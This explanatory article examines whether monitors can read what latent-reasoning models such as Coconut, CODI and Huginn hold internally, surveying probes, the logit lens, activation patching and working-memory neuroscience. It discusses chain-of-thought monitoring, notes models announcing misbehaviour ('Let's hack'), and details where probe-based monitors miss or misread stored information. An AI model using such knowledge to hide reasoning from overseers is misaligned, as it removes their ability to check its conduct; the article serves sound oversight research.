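# Can monitors read what an AI model holds in memory during latent reasoning?

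## Latent reasoning, working memory and the tools that read them

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that an AI language model carries out in its internal vectors (long lists of numbers) without writing it down as text. Ordinary reasoning models write out their steps in words before they answer. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of reasoning in the same way. The model first produces a trace of intermediate steps from the question, then produces the answer from the question and the trace. In this description, the two kinds differ only in whether the model writes the trace as text. Anyone who wants to supervise a latent reasoning model needs to know whether an outsider can still recover the unwritten trace.

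*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses a school problem in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A model that writes its reasoning writes down the 30 and the 40. The latent reasoning models in the study pass through six vectors and then output 70. If such a model follows these steps, it has to hold the 30 internally while it computes the 40.

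Neuroscientists have spent half a century on a very similar problem. A monkey or a person sees something and has to remember it for a few seconds before using it. The researchers want to know what in the brain holds the item during those seconds, and whether a recording can detect it.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network, which works on one token position at a time.

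The vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any point equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in different directions. Information stays in the stream until another layer removes it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what they read. The output layer converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

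An attention layer computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. As Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) describe in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, the layer takes the dot product of the current query with the key at its own position and at every earlier one, scales the results, and turns them into non-negative weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the current stream. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the keys and values of past tokens never change, so the model stores them in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again.

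The cache is a second place where the model can store an intermediate result. A number computed at one position can stay in the cache until the model looks it up at a much later position, and the residual streams in between need not contain it.

A model with a fixed number of layers can do only so much computation in one pass. This limit is usually called depth, and the usual way around it is for the model to write down an intermediate result and read it back as input (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). This written reasoning is the chain of thought. Information in a standard transformer only moves upward through the layers, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) observes that written tokens are the only route from a late layer back to an early one. Any long enough chain of serial steps therefore has to pass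 through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious passages. It can work because models about to misbehave have often said so plainly in their reasoning ("Let's hack"). Korbak and colleagues caution that the text can be incomplete and that some harmful acts may need little reasoning. They also warn that latent reasoning could make this kind of oversight impossible, since a model with enough internal depth might not need to write anything.

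### Coconut and CODI: feeding the last vector back

In ordinary generation, a model reduces the last layer's vector at each position to a single token before continuing. Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skips this step. The model reads the question, then a marker that starts latent mode. It uses the last layer's vector at the marker directly as the input to the next position, and repeats this for a preset number of steps (six on the arithmetic problems). A second marker then returns the model to normal text, and it writes the answer.

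Training starts from written solutions. In the first stage, latent vectors replace the first written step; in the second, they replace the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. The training loss excludes the latent positions, so the vectors are trained only to help predict what follows, not to resemble the steps they replaced. A vector that replaces "10 × 3 = 30" may therefore look nothing like the token "30". With GPT-2, a small older model, the method scored 34.1% on a standard set of school problems, compared with 16.5% for a model without reasoning steps and 42.9% for one that writes them.

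*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) runs the same loop, but a small two-layer network transforms each vector before it goes back in. The vector that leaves the top of the model therefore differs from the one that enters at the bottom, and anyone who wants to read it has to choose between them. The training differs more, because a single network learns to solve problems both with the written chain (the teacher task) and with latent vectors (the student task) at the same time. A third term in the loss pulls the student's internal activity towards the teacher's at every layer, but only at the token just before the answer, such as the colon in "The answer is:". The written steps therefore shape the latent vectors only indirectly. GPT-2 trained this way scored 43.7%, about level with the 44.1% that Shen and colleagues measured for written reasoning.

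In both designs, each latent vector has its own position in the sequence, and its keys and values stay in the cache at every layer, where all later positions can attend to them. But the residual stream at each latent step starts from only the one vector fed back from the previous step. Anything else the middle layers held at the previous position can be reached only through attention. The model can therefore get Carmen's 30 to the final sum either by copying it from vector to vector or by leaving it in the cache at the latent step that produced it and retrieving it later through attention.

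### Huginn: looping the same layers

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, do their extra computation without adding positions. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought the design wide attention in September 2026, but the open model whose internals researchers have been able to examine is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025).

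Huginn has three parts. Two layers called the prelude turn the input tokens into vectors, e. Four core layers, R, then run over and over on a state s, and two last layers, the coda, turn the final state into scores for the next token. The state begins as random noise, s₀, and each loop computes

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

for as many loops as the user chooses. In training the average was about 32, which makes eight physical layers behave like a stack of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The encoded input e comes in again at every loop, because otherwise the process would depend only on where it started. Starting from noise has a purpose too: it trains the loop to settle into the same state wherever it begins.

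Here the state really does get overwritten. At the start of each loop a learned map squeezes the old state and the input, side by side, into one vector of the normal size, and the four core layers turn that into the new state. The input is safe, since it returns every time, but a 30 that appeared at loop 5 lasts until loop 20 only if every loop in between passes it on. At the next token the state starts again from fresh noise, so the finished state of the previous token does not carry over directly either. (Geiping and colleagues also tried starting from that finished state, which saved a loop or two.)

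The cache complicates this because each loop also produces keys and values, which later tokens can look up. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard implementations store them separately for every layer and every loop. For Huginn at 32 loops, that comes to 128 sets per token from the core alone. But Geiping and colleagues found that the model also works with a much smaller cache, where later loops overwrite earlier ones. With room for 16 loops, the 17th overwrites the 1st. Even with room for only four, the model's score on a conversation benchmark did not fall. Whether a record of the early loops exists can therefore depend on how an engineer chose to save memory.

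### The delay task and three ways to record a brain

Working memory is the ability to hold information for a short time and use it. In the classic test for monkeys, a spot flashes at one of several places around the point where the animal is looking. The animal waits through a delay period, then moves its eyes to where the spot was. Nothing on the screen shows the location during the delay, so it has to be stored somewhere in the brain.

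*Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (Curtis and Sprague, 2021) reviews recordings made during the delay. In 1971 an American and a Japanese laboratory began to find neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that kept firing above their normal rate while the animal waited. Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic later showed that each of these neurons typically did this for only one or two of the possible locations. They also found that the firing lasted the whole delay of 3 or 6 seconds and was weaker before the animal made a mistake. Persistent activity became the textbook explanation of working memory, and much of the later dispute is about how far that explanation is correct.

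Much of that dispute depends on what the instruments can detect. Single-neuron recording uses a fine electrode in the tissue to detect individual impulses, or spikes, to the millisecond. It covers very few cells and requires surgery, so most of the evidence comes from animals. The results also depend on which cells are sampled. Curtis and Sprague put the share of neurons with delay activity at about 10% in the classic prefrontal site and about 50% in a neighbouring region that controls eye movements.

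Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It is harmless, and its timing is as fine as an implanted electrode's. But each sensor sums over a very large number of neurons, so EEG locates signals only roughly and misses activity that is out of step or cancels out between neighbouring cells.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates neural activity well but times it poorly, because it tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag the activity by some seconds. In one study of visual cortex that Curtis and Sprague cite, the blood signal correlated strongly with local electrical fields (r² of 0.91) and somewhat less with spiking (0.73), so it is a fair though indirect guide to neural activity. fMRI also averages over small blocks of tissue. Clusters of linked prefrontal cells lie only 0.2 to 0.8 millimetres apart, so signals from clusters with opposite preferences may cancel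 out. None of these methods directly measures the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons.

A blank recording is hard to interpret, as fMRI studies of working memory show. Human scans during simple spatial delay tasks usually show persistent activity in a strip of frontal cortex called the precentral sulcus, but none further forward, in the region that corresponds to the monkey's prefrontal site. This could mean that there was no such activity or that the scanner missed it. Curtis, Sprague and their colleagues tested patients who had lost brain tissue to surgery. Those who had lost the forward region but kept the precentral sulcus remembered locations normally, while damage to the precentral sulcus made errors larger. Magnetic stimulation of healthy volunteers during the delay gave the same result. The forward region therefore probably lacks persistent activity, at least during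 that task, but the scans alone could not have shown this.

### Probes, lenses and interventions

Language models don't have this sampling problem. A researcher with access to a model can record every number inside it, but it is hard to know what those numbers mean.

A probe, which neuroscientists call a decoder, is a small classifier trained to recover one chosen variable from internal activity. To look for Carmen's first product, a researcher would run a model on thousands of similar problems, save the vector at one latent step, label each vector with the correct product, train the classifier to predict the label, and test it on new problems. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes the simplest version, which handles yes-or-no questions by multiplying the vector by a list of learned weights and converting the result into a probability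 between 0 and 1. A probe finds only the variable a researcher chose to look for, and it learns how that variable is encoded at the location and step it was trained on.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output layer to a vector from the middle of the computation and produces a ranked list of tokens, as if the model had to choose its next token at that point. When Lincroft and colleagues read a prompt about the Eiffel Tower this way, the layer-20 vector at "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. They note that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank high, because the lens only detects what is already in the output format. Some variants relax this requirement. The tuned lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) summarises, learns a separate correction for each layer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*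 (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also read Huginn with a "coda lens", which sends the state through the model's last two layers before reading it.

In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's internal activity and observe the effect on its behaviour, much as in the lesion and stimulation studies. The common form, activation patching, takes three runs. Lincroft and colleagues run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and then "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". In the third run, they repeat the Colosseum prompt but swap in one vector from the Eiffel run. If the answer becomes "Paris", that vector held enough information to change it. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. In Carmen's problem, researchers could swap in a vector from a version with 2 crosswords, where the first product is 20, and see whether the answer drops from 70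 to 60.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a monitor has a good probe for the first product, trained on the latent step where the 30 appears, and applies it at every later step up to the final sum.

The probe may keep finding the 30. If it does, the contents of memory stay in a stable, readable form, and one probe, or even the logit lens, can read them throughout the computation.

The probe may instead fail after a step or two because the pattern of numbers that represents the 30 has changed, even though the 30 is still in the vector. Neuroscientists call this dynamic coding, and they test for it by training a decoder on one moment of the delay and applying it to another. A monitor could still read such a code, but only with a decoder that accounts for the change, such as a separate probe for each step.

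Alternatively, the 30 may be absent from the current vector and stored somewhere the probe does not read, either in the key-value cache of an earlier position or, in a brain, perhaps in temporarily altered synapses. Retraining the probe on the current vector would not help in that case. The monitor would have to read the other store, or disturb the system and measure how it responds.

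## The difference between stored, readable, used and reportable information

Suppose a probe recovers the 30 in Carmen's problem from one of the model's latent vectors. It is tempting to say that the model "has" the 30, but that could mean any of four things:

- Stored: the vector determines the 30. Someone with unlimited computing power who knew exactly how the model encodes numbers could work it out from the vector alone.
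- Readable: a particular kind of decoder, such as a linear probe, can extract the 30.
- Used: the model's answer depends on the 30, so changing it would change the answer.
- Reportable: the model can state the 30 when someone asks for it.

Information that is readable or used must be stored somewhere, but most other inferences from one of these four properties to another are invalid. A model could use the 30 to reach 70 and still give a wrong number when asked for the first product. It could also work out 10 × 3 only when asked, so a correct reply would not show that the latent steps ever contained a 30. Sion (2026) makes the same point about plans in *Before the Choice*, where a model can report that an alternative path exists without having simulated it while deciding. Experiments with a tool called the J-lens give more direct evidence about which internal contents a model can put into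 words.

### Usable information

Storage is the easiest of the four to establish and the least informative for a monitor. The standard measure is Shannon's mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, regardless of how much computation that takes. By this measure, Carmen's question already contains the 30 before the model has done anything, because "10 minutes" and "3 crosswords" fix the product. Later processing can't add information about the product, since no function of X has more mutual information with Y than X itself. The measure therefore can't distinguish a model that has computed the product from one that hasn't started.

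Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with one who must pick a decoder f from a fixed family V, for instance all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best decoder in that family:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

The usable information is the improvement over the best guess that ignores X:

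I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, the two can differ greatly. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but almost none of it is usable to a reader who cannot break the code. Decryption creates usable information, and the layers of a transformer do something similar when they compute 30 from 10 and 3.

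A small example shows how far a linear probe can fall short. Suppose a vector has two entries, a and b, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ.

| a | b | y | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The vector determines y completely, so it stores the full 1 bit. A linear probe computes its output from w₁a + w₂b + c. Any weight on a that improves the prediction when b is 0 worsens it just as much when b is 1. The probe therefore does best with zero weight on both entries and an output of 0.5 every time. Its loss is then 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) gets the same constant, 0.5, from a straight-line fit.

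Ranking the cases does not help. A common score for probes is the AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Leaving out the constant c, the two positive cases score w₁ and w₂, and the two negative ones score 0 and w₁ + w₂. Whatever the weights, exactly half of the four comparisons come out right if ties count as half. (A hard cutoff can still get three of the four cases right by fencing off one corner, so raw accuracy can make such a probe look better than it is.)

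Adding a × b as a third entry makes y = a + b − 2ab a linear function of the vector's entries, so the probe can predict y perfectly. The vector stores no more information than before, but its usable information about y has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

Something similar happens in trained networks. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) looked for the board state inside a model trained on sequences of Othello moves. Linear probes did poorly, and a two-layer nonlinear probe did much better. On a randomised network, the nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 26%, barely better than a linear probe, so its extra power alone does not explain its success on the trained model.

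V describes the observer's decoder, and the rest of the system may read the same vector differently. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, De Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) complain that brain imaging usually treats the experimenter as the receiver of a signal, when the important question is what the rest of the cortex does with it.

### Fifteen language models on the N-back task

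The N-back task is a standard test of human working memory. People see a stream of letters and report whether each letter matches the one N places earlier. The hard cases are lures, where the current letter appeared recently but at the wrong distance, such as three places back in a 2-back task.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the task to 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. These ordinary transformers have no latent steps, but they have the same residual stream and cache. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters, with one letter per line followed by "m" for a match or "-" for no match. The earlier answers in the test sequence were always correct, so mistakes could not build on each other. Gong took the model's relative preference for "m" over "-" as its answer. At N =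 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of the lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

To test whether the models had lost track of where the earlier letter was, Gong trained a logistic-regression probe on the residual stream at the current letter to separate true matches from lures. At the best depth, the probe's median AUC was 1.00 at N = 2 and 0.98 at N = 3, compared with 0.63 and 0.58 for the models' own preferences. At N = 2, it correctly labelled 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches. The probe was at chance on the input vector, before any layer had run, so the layers must have computed the distinction. The signal peaked in the middle layers and faded towards the output.

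The comparison was slightly uneven because the probe learned from many labelled matches and lures, while the models saw three solved sequences. It still shows that a single direction of the residual stream can hold nearly perfect information that hardly affects the answer.

Gong then tested whether the models failed because their attention spread over neighbouring letters instead of settling on the target. When the models missed true matches at N = 2, the most important attention heads (the separate look-up units within a layer) had strayed from the target in only 16% of cases. Sharpening their attention raised sensitivity, the distance between a model's scores for matches and non-matches in units of their spread, by a median of only 0.05.

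The other possibility was that the letters of other items influenced the decision. Gong identified the 19 dimensions of the residual stream that encode letter identity and, at every layer, halved each earlier item's component in them, except the target's. This made the distractors' letters less distinct but preserved their positions. Sensitivity rose in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.60. False alarms fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate hardly changed. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect, and removing the target's letter instead severely reduced performance (−1.54).

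Blurring a lure's letter makes it less of a lure, so this would probably have reduced errors whatever their cause. Three results together suggest a problem in readout: attention was correctly directed in most misses, sharpening it made little difference, and the probe could distinguish matches from lures. None of the interventions changed the direction the probe had found, so they do not show whether the models use a little of that information or none.

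The XOR problem also appears in Gong's smallest trained models, because whether two letters are equal is an XOR-like function of the pair. Gong fixed the attention of 720 one-layer transformers so that the current letter and the target both reached the output, but the models' sensitivity stayed within 0.07 of zero because a linear readout could not compare the two letters. Models with a second layer, a residual stream and learned position codes reached sensitivities of 6.4 to 7.2.

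Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a larger gap on a bracket-matching task. A linear probe recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma's vectors with 82% accuracy, but the model's written answers were never correct. However, the model may have needed more than the count to answer correctly.

### Is a readable answer a decision?

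When a model reasons in text, probes can sometimes read its final answer from its vectors well before the model writes it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested an explanation that doesn't require the model to have already decided. Reasoning text often mentions several candidate answers, and just before the model writes a candidate's name, the vector has to contain the information needed to write it. If that candidate is also the final answer, an answer probe will succeed whether or not the model has decided on it.

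One experiment used puzzles with several interchangeable candidates. In each correct solution by Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, before the right one had come up. They trained two probes of the same type at that position. The probe for the candidate about to be named was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, where the two probes were right 86.7% and 24.0% of the time.

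The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it in the conclusion. Accuracy in reading the answer was 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point and 85.7% one token before. A monitor tested only at one token before would have seemed able to read the model's decisions.

The same study contains a counterexample. Qwen3-8B reasoned at length on multiple-choice questions, and a probe read all of the preceding text. The final answer was readable at 63 percentage points above baseline, compared with 23 for the next option. It was already 40 points above baseline before any option letter had appeared. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. This looks much more like information about an eventual choice. The model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two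 experiments, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

Even here, a readable answer does not show when the model decided, since it might have been leaning one way and still able to change. Han and colleagues tried to settle this by changing the model's vectors as it worked on the puzzles. Their first attempt failed its own check, because steering the vector at the point where the model writes its answer changed none of 400 answers. In an exploratory follow-up, they replaced the whole vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

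### When a probe succeeds on information the model does not use

A monitor that relies on probes can mistakenly raise an alarm over information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect what the model does. It can also mistakenly treat a probe's failure to find information as proof that the information is absent.

In the philosophy of neuroscience, *Decoding the Brain* calls the first mistake the "decoder's dictum", the idea that if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the activity represents. This inference can fail in several ways, and each needs its own control.

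The probe may have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give each word type a fixed random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe can do well on them only by memorising, so the result worth reporting is how much more accurate the probe is on the real labels than on the random ones, which they call selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal decoder for such a task would only memorise, which makes the task a poor match for a real linguistic one.

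The control can be designed to test for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels among states at the same position, because success rates differ by position and its probes might only have been inferring how far along the reasoning was. The real probes still had a higher AUC than the probes with shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. A probe on latent steps needs the same check, because it could easily learn the step number and guess from that.

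Probes can also perform well on untrained networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) trained sentiment probes on the language model BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. When they compared BERT with those copies instead of with random guessing, only the probes on its middle layers still did clearly better.

A probe can also seem to read one variable when it is reading a related one. Sion tested whether Gemma-4-31B represents the path it does not take through a small branching graph. One probe identified the state on the rejected path in 69% of paired puzzles. But there were only two states at that depth, so a control that found the chosen state and picked the other one scored 82%. The probe could therefore have relied only on information about the chosen path.

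None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe reads. To show that, researchers have to intervene on the model's internals. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on nested brackets and could read the nesting depth from the residual stream. Deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder variants. Blocking a single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

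Deleting information can also mislead researchers. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that a vector may contain the same value twice, h = (y, y). If a probe finds the first copy and the researcher deletes it, a new probe can still read the second. In Jiang's small models, removing one direction left a retrained probe within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

Jiang's remedy is to repeatedly delete the direction a linear probe finds and train a new probe, until no linear probe works or a set limit is reached. The damage is then compared with the damage from deleting a random subspace of the same size. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole subspace lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random subspaces lowered it by no more than 4%. So a harmless deletion is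 weak evidence that a model doesn't use the deleted information. Further tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the depth and distance directions help to compute the attention pattern, even though deleting them from the stream had little effect.

### When a probe fails on information that is there

Neuroscientists have argued for years over remembered items that disappear from brain recordings, and probes on language models raise the same difficulty. A probe of the wrong type can miss information that the model holds, as the XOR example shows. Researchers can try a more powerful probe, but it needs stricter controls for memorisation.

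A probe may also be faulty in a way that only a positive control would reveal. Sion's first probe for the rejected path, tested under rules fixed in advance, was right in 2.0% of paired puzzles, far below the 19.5% of a simple baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice. Sion then found that the probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its low score was weak evidence that Gemma does not represent rejected paths.

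In the redesigned experiment, the probe first had to identify a label on the chosen path from twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy. Its accuracy was 40%, so Sion called the null result on the rejected path inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, the probe reached 89% on the chosen path but only 52% on the rejected path, where chance is 50%. This second null result is some evidence, but only about that probe at that position.

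When Han and colleagues tried the more elaborate probe, which reads all the preceding text, on their puzzles, only 2 of the 12 probes for the next candidate improved on their training data. A simpler probe, in a different set-up, had read the next candidate from the same model with 96.6% accuracy. They attributed the failure to the probe or its training and drew no conclusion about the model.

They also measured the final-answer probe's sensitivity by adding the correct candidate's vector to the states in the first experiment. The probe scored 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. It scored 22.1% without the added vector, which suggests a very weak signal if the model encodes its answer in that vector's direction. If the model encodes its answer another way, the test is little evidence of how strong the signal is.

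Finally, the sample may be too small. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, treat a probe as a statistical test in which only a fraction α of the inputs carry the signal. The smallest fraction that a test can reliably detect is about

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

where n is the number of examples, s is the distance between the two classes in units of their spread, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the false-alarm rate and the detection rate that the researcher wants. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.5. With s = 2 and 100 examples, α* is then about 25%, and 400 examples bring it down to about 13%. If a model computed Carmen's 30 at a given latent step in only one problem out of ten, and took some other route in the rest, the test with 100 examples would probably miss it, and the one with 400 would catch it only a little more often than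 not. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result from a test this weak as "underpowered".

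## Reading intermediate results from models trained on written reasoning

The logit lens often recovers CODI's intermediate results on school arithmetic. Shen and colleagues looked for the reference solution's intermediate results among the five highest-ranked tokens at each latent step, using only problems that their GPT-2 version had answered correctly. They found a match 97.1% of the time for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three.

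These figures leave out every problem the model got wrong, which was more than half of them. They come without a comparison with chance, and a match doesn't tell anyone whether the model needed the number. Shen and colleagues did test whether the decoded numbers could account for CODI's accuracy. They trained an ordinary GPT-2 to write out only numbers of the kind they had decoded, such as "20, 7, 27", before its answer. It scored 34.0%, compared with 43.7% for CODI, so CODI's vectors may carry more than those numbers. (The two models' training also differed, which could explain some of the gap.)

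### Answers that don't need the latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models use their latent steps, because there is little point in reading a vector that a model ignores. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion). The tasks were school arithmetic and two logic datasets built from made-up categories. In ProsQA, a model gets a long list of rules and has to find a path through them. For example, if Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, and every wumpus is a zhorpus, then Tom is a zhorpus. PrOntoQA asks true-or-false questions of the same kind, with fewer misleading paths.

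Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped latent reasoning after zero to five of the usual six steps and compared the resulting answer with the answer after all six. For models that reason in text, they cut off whole written steps instead. The table shows the average share of steps each model needed before its answer stopped changing.

| Task and base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
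| Arithmetic, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA, Llama | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic tasks, the latent models almost always gave their usual answer without taking any latent steps. Accuracy on these tasks also barely changed (by at most 0.2 percentage points) when Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced every latent vector with the average vector for its position, which removes any information specific to the problem.

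Yet a GPT-2 trained with Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a GPT-2 trained to answer directly. The comparison is unfair, because Coconut's training includes written solutions that the direct model never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could each answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning, depending on a control token. In the GPT-2 model that used Coconut for its latent reasoning, direct and latent answers both scored 94.2% on ProsQA. The apparent benefit of latent reasoning on this task probably came from the training.

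Hao and colleagues found several candidate categories in Coconut's early ProsQA vectors and suggested that it searches many paths in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the top candidate in those vectors is already the model's final answer. They don't rule out a search while the model reads the question, and they cite concurrent work in which small models trained from scratch on latent reasoning search in parallel. PrOntoQA may not require a search, because always moving to the category with the most rules attached solves every problem in it. A model could find that category by counting how often each one appears in the prompt.

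On arithmetic, by contrast, using average vectors lowered the models' accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 points. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed the latent steps entirely from their own GPT-2 models. Coconut's arithmetic accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%, while neither lost more than 0.2 points on ProsQA.

But a model can depend on its latent steps without benefiting much from them. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode models, latent reasoning beat direct answers on arithmetic by 5.9 points in one of four comparisons. In the other three, the difference ranged from 2.4 points worse to 0.9 points better. Aswal and colleagues also trained a Coconut variant with occasional examples from other stages of the curriculum. It scored 30.8% with its latent steps and 39.1% without them.

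### Carmen's problem, vector by vector

Dilgren and Wiegreffe read latent vectors only from the arithmetic models, because only those models seemed to use their latent steps. They applied the logit lens to each vector and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. The table shows what they found when Coconut on GPT-2 solved Carmen's problem, where the correct results are 30, 40 and 70. It has seven rows because the model also computes a vector at its last latent position, though the next input is the end marker instead of that vector.

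| Vector | Highest-ranked token | Numbers from the solution further down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer marker | 3 (second), 10 (third), 30 (tenth) |
| 2 | 30 | |
| 3 | end-of-text marker | |
| 4 | answer marker | 5 (second), 8 (third) |
| 5 | 40 | |
| 6 | answer marker | 30 (second) |
| 7 | 70 | |

This is very close to the written solution. The operands 3 and 10 come first, then their product, 30, then 5 and 8, then their product, 40. The 30 drops out of the top three tokens in vectors 3, 4 and 5 and returns in vector 6, just before the model has to add it to the 40. A monitor that read only the top three tokens of one of those three vectors would have missed the 30.

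A single example like this is easy to overinterpret, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search program that applies the same standard to over a thousand problems. The program starts from the final step of a known solution and works backwards. Each intermediate result must appear in the top ten tokens of some vector, and its operands must appear in earlier vectors. The program ignores operators because they rarely appear.

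For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the complete reference solution for 54% of correct answers. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the program take operands from the question, rather than find them in a vector, raised it to 93%. In the other three models, the program mostly found results but not operands. It found a solution for 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could take operands from the question, but for only 8% to 17% when it couldn't.

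Ten tokens at each of seven vectors give many chances for an accidental match. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists are not long enough to match just any solution. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the real solution and the others, though, because Carmen's question contains the real solution's operands but few of the numbers the other solutions start from.

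Correct solutions also turned up for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. In one problem, Bailey has some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut computed the 40 but answered 140, apparently adding where it should have subtracted. Yet 60 still ranked sixth in the list at the answer position. A monitor that only checked whether the right number appeared in the list would have approved this answer.

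Some of the failures come from the search. In a problem about crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 and then adds 46. Coconut's vectors contained 36 and 46 but not 76, and the model probably added all three numbers at once. The lens also reads one token at a time, so it handles decimals and percentages badly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on how readable the models are.

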